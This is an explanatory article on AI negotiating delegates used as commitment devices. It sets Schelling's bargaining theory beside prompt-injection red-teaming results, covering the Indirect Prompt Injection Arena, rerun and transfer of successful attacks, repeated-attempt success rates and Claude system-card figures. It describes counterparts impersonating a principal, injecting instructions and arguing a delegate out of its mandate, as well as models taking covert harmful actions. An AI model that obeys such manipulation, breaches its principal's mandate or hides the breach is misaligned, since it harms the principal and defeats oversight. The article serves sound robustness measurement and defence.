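# Worst-case and average-case robustness of AI delegates used as commitments

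## Why a delegate's resistance to manipulation decides its value as a commitment

In bargaining theory, a party makes a commitment by giving up its freedom to concede, so that the other party must accept the terms offered or go without a deal. One long-standing way to do this is to send an agent who has fixed instructions and no power to change them. A firm or person can now send an AI system instead, usually a large language model connected to software that lets it make and accept offers. The system works as a commitment only if it keeps to its instructions when the other side tries to make it abandon them.

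Researchers measure a delegate's resistance to manipulation in two broad ways. An average-case measure gives the share of inputs in some collection that the delegate withstands. A worst-case measure tests whether any input in a stated set can manipulate it. The same delegate can do very well on average and badly in the worst case, so a bargainer planning to rely on it needs to know which result to trust.

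### Schelling's argument

*An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), by the economist Thomas Schelling, gives the classic account of commitment and became chapter 2 of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). It considers bargains in which more for one side means less for the other. When a buyer and a seller both prefer a whole range of prices to no sale, at least one of them would concede further from any price inside the range if pressed, and the other knows it. Nothing in the situation singles out a price. Eventually one of them makes the last concession because he expects that the other will not concede.

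A party that cannot concede therefore has an advantage over one that merely says it will not. As Schelling puts it, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". His example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. The buyer can announce that $16,000 is his limit, but the seller has little reason to believe him. If he instead makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows of the bet can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

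An agent can commit a buyer as the bet does. If a board of directors authorises its agent to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months, the agent has no power to concede. The instructions must be difficult or impossible to change, and the other side must be able to see this, because a buyer who binds himself in secret gives up flexibility and gains nothing.

Schelling also described how such commitments fail. The seller may find the third party and offer him a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, so the bet only moves the negotiation to a different person. A side that commits itself to more than the other can concede gets no deal. A commitment can also fail through what Schelling called casuistry, which is showing an opponent that he is not really committed, that he has miscalculated his commitment, or that its terms have several meanings. Casuistry matters most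 for a delegate that reads and answers messages, because its commitment is only as reliable as its resistance to argument.

Laboratory evidence supports the theory in part: commitment worked, but people used it to demand less than the theory predicts. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of people divide 12 euros. One player proposed a division, and if the other refused it, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first make an irrevocable commitment, visible to the proposer, to a minimum share. In theory, a purely self-interested responder should commit to 10 euros and get it. The actual responders committed to about half the money and little more.

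In an older experiment with human delegates, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001, *Strategic Delegation*) found that a proposer's share rose when he acted through a delegate, although that delegate did not serve as a commitment. When the proposer could not observe a responder's delegation, the responder received a smaller share, because others expected his delegate to be more willing to accept tough offers. This result is consistent with Schelling's condition that the other side must see the commitment.

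### An AI delegate and its mandate

A delegate is an AI system with authority to decide or bargain on behalf of a person or organisation, its principal. The principal gives the delegate a mandate, which is a set of instructions and limits, such as a lowest acceptable price. The counterpart is the party on the other side, who gains if the delegate departs from the mandate.

Such arrangements already exist, at least as experiments. In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic had its Claude model interview 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each employee's answers shaped the standing instructions of a separate agent. In the run that counted, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without going back to their principals for approval. The participants were colleagues, and Anthropic did not make the market especially adversarial. It does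 not think real deployments should work this way, and it named the manipulation of agents as a danger in markets where firms have more at stake.

A delegate need not share its principal's temperament. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied language models bargaining over supply contracts, where the models' own offers and acceptances set the terms. They distinguished the principal's economic patience from the patience written into the delegate's instructions. The instructed patience accounted for 90% of the explained variance in who got how much. This is close to what Schelling described: an impatient seller can send a patient delegate, provided that the delegate stays patient.

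Suppose an item costs a seller $60,000 and a buyer values it at $120,000. If they bargained in person, they would settle at the midpoint, $90,000. The seller instead sends an AI delegate instructed to sell at $110,000 and no lower. If the delegate holds firm, the buyer pays $110,000, because that is still better for him than not buying. If the buyer manipulates the delegate, it sells at $70,000.

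The delegate's commitment value is how much more the seller gets by using it than the 90 she would get by bargaining in person. If the delegate gives way, she ends up worse off than if she had never sent it. Like the theory, the example assumes that the buyer will accept a small share without resentment. But Schelling acknowledged that an enraged party might refuse out of spite, and Chlaß and Miettinen observed even splits, which are a reason to treat 110 as an illustration rather than a forecast.

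### Evidence that people use software agents as commitments

Most of the behavioural evidence comes from a public goods game rather than from bargaining over a price. In the collective-risk dilemma, group members pay into a common account over several rounds, and if the total falls short of a target, they will probably lose the money they kept. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) tested groups of six with a 90% risk of loss. The target was reached by 66.7% of the 12 groups whose members played for themselves, 87% of the 15 groups whose members each chose a ready-made agent, and 87.5% of the 8 groups whose members configured their own agents. The researchers suggested that the agents worked as commitment devices, since participants could not abandon the plan halfway or retaliate when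 others paid too little. But the samples are small, and three fewer successes among the 15 groups would have reduced their success rate to that of the groups without agents.

A larger experiment had more mixed results. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) tested 460 people in groups of four, with a 50% risk. People who delegated made non-zero contributions more often. But when participants could choose among five contribution levels, 91% of the groups that played for themselves reached the target, compared with roughly half of the groups that delegated. People playing for themselves could adjust as the total rose, but the programmed agents kept to their programs and often missed the target, even though nobody was attacking them.

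Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) reviewed this work in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* and concluded that delegation seems to work as a form of behavioural commitment. They also noted that most participants in the collective-risk experiments would have preferred to play the game themselves, and that people who know they face a computer player may learn to exploit it.

These experiments address only half of what matters to a seller with an AI delegate. The participants were guarding against their own temptation to change course. Their agents followed simple numerical rules and read no messages, so no other player could talk them into anything. A bargaining delegate also has to withstand other people's attempts to persuade it.

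### How a counterpart can break the mandate

From here on, manipulation means any input from the counterpart that makes the delegate breach its mandate. This deliberately wide definition covers honest argument as well as deceit. If the buyer truthfully shows that the market has weakened, and the delegate then sells at 70 against its instructions, the commitment has failed just as it would have if the buyer had lied. A principal who wants the delegate to respond to such news can write that into the mandate, but doing so gives the buyer something to argue about.

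Ordinary argument is the oldest method and corresponds to Schelling's casuistry. The buyer may plead hardship, or argue that the limit of 110 was never meant for a case like his, or that the seller would be better off with a quick sale. Language models may be more vulnerable to this than a stubborn clerk, because their developers train them to respond to reasons and to help the people they talk with.

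A counterpart might also pose as the seller's manager, or as the company that operates the software, and announce that the limit has changed. This could not work in Schelling's example, because the directors were unable to meet and both sides knew that no new instruction could arrive. But an AI delegate is often reachable at any hour. If its principal's instructions and its counterpart's messages both arrive as text, it may have to judge from the text alone who wrote it.

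Prompt injection refers to text or images that a model wrongly treats as instructions from someone entitled to give them. These may appear in the buyer's own message or in a document or web page that the delegate reads while working. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) defines the term more broadly in *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, as any user input designed to make a model behave in an unintended way.

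Language models do not inherently distinguish instructions from data, according to the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. Developers have tried to detect injected instructions, mark off untrusted material, and train models to give real instructions priority, but the agency says all these approaches try to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. It prefers to regard a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a system that an outsider can induce to use its powers for the outsider's benefit. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the agency's resulting advice that designers should reduce the risk and its impact, and that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

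A delegate used as a commitment needs strong resistance to manipulation. Schelling observed that a bargainer known to be unavailable for messages may have the advantage, because nothing the other side says can deter him. A sealed offer has this property, and so does a messenger sent too far away to receive new orders. A delegate that negotiates in ordinary language lacks this property, because it must read the buyer's messages to bargain.

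### Errors at random and errors that someone looks for

Every delegate makes some mistakes, and a principal can tolerate many of them. In the same public-goods game, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma is better* that people do better with a badly chosen delegate than when they play and make the mistakes themselves. These accidental mistakes may hurt the principal, but an opponent's chance to profit from them does not make them more frequent.

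Suppose a tester sends 100 different messages to the seller's delegate, and it holds to 110 in 99 cases. Two kinds of delegate could produce this result. The first has about a one in a hundred chance of selling at 70, whatever the buyer writes. The second sells at 70 every time it reads one particular message and holds to 110 every time it reads any of the other 99. A buyer who picks one of the 100 messages blindly does equally well against either delegate. A buyer who has found the message that worked in the test can pay 70 to the second delegate whenever he likes, but knowing that message gives him no advantage against the first.

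Real language models probably fall between these extremes, since many give varying replies to the same input and some inputs work far more often than others. The terms researchers use to report their tests therefore need careful definition. An attempt is one trial of one manipulation against the delegate or a copy of it. A benchmark is a standard set of test cases for comparing systems. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attempts that succeed, though some researchers instead report the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds.

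The attack success rate (ASR) can differ greatly depending on whether attempts or scenarios are counted. Suppose a test makes 10 attempts in each of 100 bargaining scenarios, and 10 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The ASR by attempts is 1%. If the 10 successes fall in 10 different scenarios, the ASR by scenarios is 10%. Both figures are correct, but the second is more relevant to a buyer who may try ten times.

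The rate also affects what the buyer does before he sends any messages, because Schelling's buyer and seller concede based on what they expect of each other. A buyer who expects the delegate to hold pays 110, but one who believes he can easily find a message that makes it give in stands to gain 40 by looking for that message first. So a delegate that holds 99% of the time may be a strong commitment or a weak one, depending on whether its failures are random or the buyer can trigger them, and on how many attempts he can make.

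## Average-case robustness and what a benchmark score measures

Most published figures on how well AI systems resist manipulation are averages. Average-case robustness is how often a delegate keeps to its mandate over a given distribution of inputs, where the distribution lists the inputs the delegate might receive and how likely each one is. Write h(x) for the probability that the delegate holds when it receives the input x, and D for the distribution. Then

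average-case robustness = E[h(x)], with x drawn from D.

Average-case robustness is the sum, over all inputs, of the probability that the delegate holds on each input multiplied by how often that input occurs. If every input in D is an attack, the expected ASR per attempt is one minus this sum.

The delegate described earlier gives way to only one message, so it held in 99 of the tester's 100 cases. If one ordinary buyer in 10,000 writes that message, the delegate's robustness against ordinary buyers is 99.99%. Against buyers who all know the message, its robustness is zero. The delegate is the same each time, so a robustness figure means little without the distribution of messages used to calculate it.

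Researchers knew before they began testing language models that average-case robustness depends on how testers draw their examples. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) makes this point about systems that sort inputs into categories. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), Robey, Chamon and colleagues placed the average case and the worst case at two ends of a spectrum and proposed a standard between them, which requires a system to withstand most disturbances rather than all.

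*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to attack success rates (ASRs). It treats a measured ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, which is defined only once someone specifies what counts as success, what the attackers want, what resources they have, and how to combine the results of separate attempts. Comparing two ASRs that differ on these points is like comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. The person or program that judges each attempt can also be wrong. A seller can judge attempts more easily than most testers can, because she only has to check whether her delegate sold below 110.

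The choice of attacks alone can greatly change a score. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five fixed types of attack against the same undefended model, Qwen3.6-27B, on 420 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal. Two of the five never succeeded, while another succeeded 33.1% of the time. The average over all five was 17.7%, but this weights each type equally, and there is no particular reason to think real attackers would use them equally often.

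Prompt injections are rare on ordinary web pages. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, or roughly one per 100,000 addresses. An agent that obeyed every injection it read would still behave properly on about 99.999% of pages drawn at random from that scan. This figure would not reassure a seller, because her counterpart chooses what her delegate reads and can include an injection.

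### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the 2025 Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week public competition. The security company Gray Swan hosted it with help from AI developers and government institutes in Britain and the United States. 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios for a share of $40,000 in prizes. The models used software tools such as email or shopping services in 18 scenarios, worked on computer code in 15, and operated a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard in 8.

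In each scenario, the participant controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email or a comment in a file, and tried to make the model take a specific harmful action. A program checked whether the model had taken the action. In most scenarios, a second judge then scored the model's reply to its user, and the attack counted only if the reply gave no sign that anything was wrong.

After removing exact duplicates, the organisers had 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes, an overall ASR of 3.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, 8.5% of about 19,600. The rates for individual models leave out four scenarios from a pilot round. Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time when models used tools, 3.1% when they operated a computer and 2.5% when they worked on code.

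Two of the competition's rules lower these rates in ways that matter for a commitment. Participants could see how a model responded before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 of their attempts. The unsubmitted attempts, many presumably rough drafts, count in the denominator of these rates but cannot count as successes. As a share of submissions, the overall ASR is 12.8%.

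Requiring concealment also excludes cases that a seller would care about. If a delegate sells at 70 and then openly reports the sale, the seller has still lost her commitment. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, but only about half of those cases met the second judge's criteria. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the harmful action 1% to 3% of the time.

### Why attackers still broke the model with a 0.5% rate

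Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.5%. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on it, so roughly 60 succeeded, spread across 13 (35.1%) of the 37 scenarios that count towards the published rates. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, participants succeeded at least once in every scenario.

*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that the number of successful attacks on all 13 models grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign of a plateau. Participants could reword a successful attack and score again, because the organisers removed an attack only if it exactly matched another on the same model and scenario. The steady growth therefore does not show that participants kept finding new weaknesses at a constant rate. Some of the curves of successes against attempts became steeper between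 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found an effective strategy and begun reusing it.

The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of attempts, and about the same share of submissions and successes. The researchers say that a small number of skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. But the top 50 succeeded roughly in proportion to how often they tried, so the concentration may be due as much to persistence as to skill.

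Individual attacks are better evidence of skill. When the researchers sorted the attempts into 27 broad strategies, no strategy succeeded more than 4.3% of the time. But one participant produced a group of 63 nearly identical successful attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on 9 models. Knowing the general strategies apparently helped attackers much less than having the right text.

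The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, which helps to settle whether a robust model's failures are random or whether a counterpart can trigger them. If Claude Opus 4.5 failed at random in 0.5% of attempts, the attacks that had broken it once would break it again about 0.5% of the time. Instead, Claude and GPT models failed again on at least half of the attacks that had already worked on them. The researchers had only 44 such attacks for Opus 4.5 and reran each one only once, but the gap between 0.5% and 50% is too large to be due to chance. Of the two imaginary delegates described earlier, Opus 4.5 is much closer to the one that fails on particular messages.

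A buyer might find such a message by practising on a different model. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks seldom transferred in the opposite direction, and none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5. So a seller whose delegate runs on a weaker model may be vulnerable to attacks developed against stronger ones. A seller with the strongest model is safer from attacks developed on other models, but a low average attack success rate does not protect her from a buyer who already has an attack that works.

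### The denominator

In November 2025, Anthropic published results for a version of Claude that operates a web browser. An automated attacker, which tried and combined techniques already known to be effective, had 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 with the company's newest safeguards in place. This rate is the share of all attacks the model encountered that succeeded, not the share of environments where at least one of the 100 attempts succeeded.

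Each of Anthropic's figures rests on about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. Suppose there were 3,000, with 100 in each of 30 environments. An ASR of 1.4% would then mean 42 successes. The same rate would result whether all 42 occurred in a single environment (3% of the environments) or the attacker succeeded at least once in all 30.

The table below shows Claude Opus 4.5's results on both tests. The figures are compatible because each is a share of something different.

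| Test | Share of what | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Competition (Dziemian and colleagues) | About 12,000 attempts | 0.5% |
| Competition | 37 scenarios | 35.1% broken at least once |
| Rerun of successful attacks | 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model | 2.5% |
| Rerun of successful attacks | 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 | At least 50% |
| Browser test, model alone (Anthropic) | All attacks encountered | 8.0% |
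| Browser test, newest safeguards | All attacks encountered | 1.4% |

### Near-duplicate attacks

A tester can also distort an average by counting the same attack many times. Suppose a test of the seller's delegate consists of ten different tricks, and two of them always work. The ASR is 20%. If the tester adds 90 rewordings of one of the working tricks, the ASR rises to 92%, although the delegate still has the same two weaknesses. If the developer then trains the delegate to resist that trick, the ASR falls to 1%. A buyer who knows the other trick can still pay 70 whenever he likes, but the seller may think the problem is nearly solved. Adding 90 rewordings of a trick that never works would instead have lowered the original 20% to 2%.

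Public collections of attacks are very repetitive. Damianakis and Psounis merged 20 of them and found that 48.8% of the 868,374 records were exact copies of others. Removing exact copies is easy, and it shrank one collection from 321,888 records to 4,190, but it leaves reworded attacks in place.

Developers often harden a model by using an automated tool to find attacks that work and then training the model to resist them. He and colleagues investigated what happens when developers rely on a large number of similar attacks. To see whether the tool that finds more attacks produces the more robust model, they ran two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 training tasks. PISmith broke the model on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke it on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the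 model on each collection, then tested both copies on 40 new tasks with three kinds of attack absent from both collections.

The model trained on PISmith's attacks, the larger collection, was less robust than the one trained on RL-Hammer's. The most successful of the three kinds of attack broke it in 47.5% of the tasks, against 27.5% for the other model. He and colleagues call the highest of the three averages the worst-case ASR, which is a much weaker notion than the strict worst case over every possible input. Their explanation for the weaker defence is that once a tool finds a strategy that works, it tends to reuse it across tasks in different words. Both tools reward variety, but they measure only variety of wording. A model trained on thousands of versions of a few tricks may learn to resist those and remain vulnerable to others.

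The evidence for this is only suggestive. As Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* points out, the main comparison is 19 broken tasks against 11, and the researchers had chosen the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. PISmith's collection also gave the worse result in two of the three other comparisons, which used a different model or training method, but the results in all three differed by only one or two tasks. He and colleagues do not claim that lack of variety is the only cause, and they have not checked their automated measure of variety against human judgement.

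Their own tool, which earns an extra reward for successful attacks that use a new strategy, provides some further support. It collected 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, more than either of the other tools. The model trained on these attacks did best of the three, with a highest rate of 20.0% under the same training method. So a large collection does no harm if it also covers many strategies.

The experiment concerned training data, but the same applies to test scores. If a test contains thousands of versions of a few tricks, its average mostly reflects how the delegate handles those few. A vendor's claim that its system withstood 10,000 attacks is hard to interpret without knowing how many of them were really different.

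A tester should keep the duplicates only when the test is a sample of what real buyers send. If nine in ten buyers try the same plea of hardship, that plea should make up nine-tenths of the test. Duplicates from an automated tool don't show how often buyers try a plea, because their frequency depends mostly on the tool.

### What averages are good for

An average is the right measure when nobody is looking for the delegate's weaknesses. Many people who deal with a seller's delegate will misread the listing, ask confused questions or make a half-hearted plea for a discount. If this leads the delegate to sell at 70 instead of 110 in 1% of cases, the seller can expect an average price of 109.6, which she could not learn from a worst-case measure. She may reasonably decide to accept the loss.

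She does need to check that her buyers continue to behave as they did in the test, because people copy tricks that work. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) found that targets of prompt-injection attacks later reused 10.0% of the attacks that had succeeded against them and 0.72% of those that had failed. If ordinary buyers copy tricks in this way, a message that one in 10,000 of them used to write by chance could become common, and the average from the test would no longer apply.

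Averages are also useful for measuring progress between versions, as long as the attacks and the denominator stay the same. Without safeguards, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an ASR of 13.8% in Anthropic's browser test, compared with 8.0% for Opus 4.5. Replacing the old safeguards with the new ones reduced the rate for Opus 4.5 from 7.6% to 1.4%. These differences are good evidence of improvement against that attacker, but Anthropic says a 1% rate still represents meaningful risk.

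The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which took part in the Arena, makes a similar case for comparing models. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attackers succeeded at least once against every model, but that their success rates differed sharply across models and that this can help users choose between them. A seller could not have predicted these differences from the models' general ability, because in the Arena, scores on a difficult science test were only weakly related to ASR, and the relation was not statistically significant.

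However, even the ranking of models can depend on the distribution of attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly the most vulnerable model in the competition. But when the researchers reran the 2,679 successful attacks, 45% succeeded against it, compared with 53% against Qwen3 VL 235B and 51% against Nova 1 Premier.

The reruns also show a bias in the other direction. A test made up only of strong attacks can make a delegate look far weaker than it would be against ordinary counterparts. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 8.5% of the time when the attempts included all the failures, and 45% when every attack had already worked on some model. The difference was even larger in an earlier competition. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, collected 1.8 million attacks, of which just over 60,000 (about 3%) succeeded. Attacks in the benchmark they built from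 this data succeeded nearly 100% of the time against every agent they tested. A seller who saw only the benchmark might give up on AI delegates altogether, even if few of her buyers would ever try such attacks.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their attack success rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of real-world success rates. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to bring about, while a real attacker would usually have to find this out. They also attacked the models without the additional filters that many companies use. But each attack was a single insertion, and the attacker could not continue the conversation after seeing the model's reply, whereas a buyer bargaining with a delegate can normally send another message.

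## Success within repeated attempts

A buyer who can send another message after the first one fails wants to know how likely he is to succeed at least once. Write q(k) for the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This is easiest to calculate if every attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one is no help in predicting the next. The delegate then holds on a single attempt with probability 1 − p, and on all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore

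q(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If the seller's delegate gives way on 1% of attempts, a buyer who tries 10 times has a 9.6% chance of paying 70 instead of 110. The chance rises to 63% with 100 attempts and 99% with 459.

### Why real attempts are not independent

Language models rarely satisfy the formula's assumptions. A delegate may give in easily in one kind of sale and almost never in another. A run of failures therefore suggests that the sale is a hard one, and the buyer's next attempt is less likely to succeed than his first was. Attempts can also be nearly identical. In the competition described earlier, attacks that had already worked on a Claude model worked again at least half the time, although most attacks on these models failed. Resending a failed message is probably a poor use of an attempt.

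To allow for differences between cases, let p_i be the probability that an attempt succeeds in case i. If the attempts within each case are independent, then

q(k) = 1 − the average of (1 − p_i)^k over all cases.

The table below applies this to three imaginary delegates that sell items from many listings. Averaged over all listings, each delegate gives way on 1% of attempts.

| Delegate | q(1) | q(10) | q(100) |
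|---|---|---|---|
| A: gives way on 1% of attempts in every listing | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| B: gives way on 10% of attempts in one listing in ten, never in the rest | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| C: always gives way in one listing in a hundred, never in the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A test that made one attempt per listing would give all three delegates the same score. But a buyer with 100 attempts beats delegate A in most listings and delegate C in only one of every hundred. C's owner could do even better by finding that listing and selling the item herself.

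For a given average p, q(k) is highest when every case is equally easy, as with delegate A. When the successes are concentrated in a few cases, many of them repeat a success the buyer already had. The simple formula, applied to the average p, therefore gives an upper limit on q(k), but only if the buyer's attempts do not improve with practice.

### Claude Opus 4.5 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports a test by Gray Swan using its Agent Red Teaming benchmark, drawn from the competition of 1.8 million attacks mentioned earlier. Gray Swan used attacks that had worked on several models and measured success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Each attempt was one attack from this fixed collection, so the attacker could not adapt to the model's responses. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates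 as 4.7%, 33.6% and 63%.

If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a 4.7% success rate on the first attempt would imply 38% within 10 attempts and 99% within 100. The first prediction is slightly higher than the observed rate, and the second is far higher. Some cases must therefore have withstood a long series of attacks that worked in others.

One simple explanation is that there are two kinds of case. Suppose that in 63% of cases each attempt succeeds with probability 7.5%, and in the other 37% no attempt ever succeeds. Then

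q(k) = 0.63 × (1 − 0.925^k),

which gives 4.7% at 1 attempt, 34% at 10 and 63% at 100. These match the reported figures almost exactly.

Under this explanation, a buyer should become discouraged fairly quickly. His first attempt has a 4.7% chance of success. After 10 failures, his next attempt has a 3.3% chance, because he is more likely to be facing a delegate he cannot break. After 50 failures, the chance is only 0.25%.

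However, many other mixtures fit the three numbers equally well, and the data don't establish that the 37% can never fail. If attempts in those cases succeeded one time in 10,000, the results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts would be the same to the nearest percentage point. The test can show only that about 37% of cases survived 100 attempts of this kind.

The 63% figure probably includes direct injections and jailbreaks, in which the attacker writes to the model directly, as well as indirect injections, which are hidden in outside material. The 2025 system card has one chart for indirect injections alone and another for all three kinds of attack. For indirect injections alone, Anthropic later reported a 16.5% success rate within 100 attempts against Opus 4.5, after it and Gray Swan corrected grading errors. The 63% figure is arguably more relevant to a seller, because a buyer who bargains with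 the seller's delegate also writes to it directly.

A seller can also use these figures to decide how many messages to allow. If she cuts a buyer off after 10 failed attempts, the success rate she faces is q(10), which was 33.6% for Opus 4.5, instead of the 63% at 100 attempts. This only works if she recognises the attempts and the buyer cannot return under another name.

### Later Claude models

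Few developers publish results for different numbers of attempts. VentureBeat compared four developers after the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and found that only Anthropic did. OpenAI gave a single robustness score for GPT-5.5, 0.963 against attacks it already knew, and Google's launch materials for Gemini 3 had no figure. Most of the record over time therefore comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

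The table below shows the results of these tests, all for models without extra safeguards and with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts. The last column shows what the simple formula predicts from the rate per attempt.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Cases broken at least once | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 10.0% within 200 | 45% |
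| Opus 4.6, coding | 0.0% | 0.0% within 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | 100% |
| Opus 4.6, browser | 0.29% | 2.1% within 10 | 2.9% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 57.5% within 200 | 100% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 62.8% within 10 | 98% |
| Opus 5, fixed benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 32.5% within 200 | 67% |
| Opus 5, graphical interface | 0.54% | 7.1% within 200 | 66% |
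| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 8.5% within 10 | 31% |

An attempt means something different in each kind of test. In the coding and graphical-interface tests, it is one attack by Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves with practice and gets 200 attempts at each scenario. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the coding attacker had practised on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models before attacking Opus 5. In the graphical-interface test, which has 14 scenarios, the attacker practised directly on the test cases.

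The browser test of Opus 4.6 used 10 different attack texts in each of 389 scenarios and counted only the attacks that the model saw. For Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, Anthropic used attacks by professional testers in 129 environments, again with 10 attempts each. Anthropic calls this test adaptive but also says the environments contain the attacks, so it is unclear how much the attacks changed from one model to the next.

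Only the first Opus 5 row comes from a clearly fixed set of attacks. Gray Swan and its partners ran a new competition with 28 scenarios and kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across models. On this set, the attack success rate rose from 0.5% at 1 attempt to 5.5% within 15 for Opus 4.8, and from 3.1% to 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt on Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 attempts on Opus 5. The comparison is not quite even, because Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and other companies' models as offered to the public.

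The label "1 attempt" in the earlier system cards is also misleading. Anthropic reported a rate of 0.71% for Opus 4.5 at 1 attempt in the graphical-interface test with extended thinking off. The test has 14 scenarios, so a single success with one try at each would already give a rate of 7.1%. The published figure must therefore be an average over many attempts, and an attacker who improves with practice would succeed less often than this average on the first try.

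### Equal averages in practice

Two of the Opus 5 results closely resemble the imaginary delegates A, B and C. Attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate per attempt in coding (0.56%) and graphical interfaces (0.54%), but the successes were spread differently across scenarios. Within 200 attempts per scenario, the roughly 45 coding successes fell in 13 of 40 scenarios (32.5%), while all 15 successes in graphical interfaces fell in one of 14 (7.1%). With so few scenarios, chance could explain some of this gap, and the two attackers had also practised differently.

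The browser test allows a cleaner comparison because each model faced the same environments and number of attempts. Attacks succeeded on 3.70% of attempts against Opus 5 and only 0.93% against Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model. But they succeeded at least once in 11 of the 129 environments for Opus 5 and 9 for Sonnet 5. In the environments where each model was vulnerable, the success rate was more than 40% for Opus 5 and about 13% for Sonnet 5. The fourfold difference in averages would matter much less to a seller whose buyers try ten times than to one whose buyers try once.

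A safeguard can even improve one measure while the other gets worse. When Anthropic added a detector of injected instructions to another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, the success rate of attacks in coding fell from 0.45% to 0.41% of attempts, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. Chance is a more likely explanation for the rise than the detector making the model weaker. Reporting only the success rate per attempt would have shown a small improvement.

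### What the trend across models shows

Changing the attacker can affect measured robustness more than changing the model. In November 2025, Opus 4.5 with extended thinking withstood all 200 attempts in every graphical-interface scenario. Since this left no room to measure improvement, Anthropic obtained a stronger version of the attacker from Gray Swan. With the same model, setting and number of attempts, the new attacker succeeded at least once in 78.6% of scenarios. Opus 4.6 did no better by this measure, although the attacker's success rate per attempt was 17.8%, compared with 28.0% for Opus 4.5.

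Anthropic cautions that this attacker had advantages that real ones usually lack. It had practised against Claude, the scenarios were simple, and the model always came across the injected text. But the result makes the earlier 0% much less reassuring. The value of q(200) depends on both the delegate and the attacker, so a seller cannot assume that a value measured against one attacker will hold against a more skilful buyer.

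The coding results did not improve steadily either. The attacker succeeded against Opus 4.6 in none of the scenarios, against Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 and against Opus 5 in 13 of 40. The attacker had more models to practise on over time, so these figures do not prove that the later models were weaker. However, VentureBeat reports that, according to the system card for Opus 4.8, it did worse in coding than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. A seller who upgrades her delegate should therefore repeat her tests instead of assuming that the newer model is more robust.

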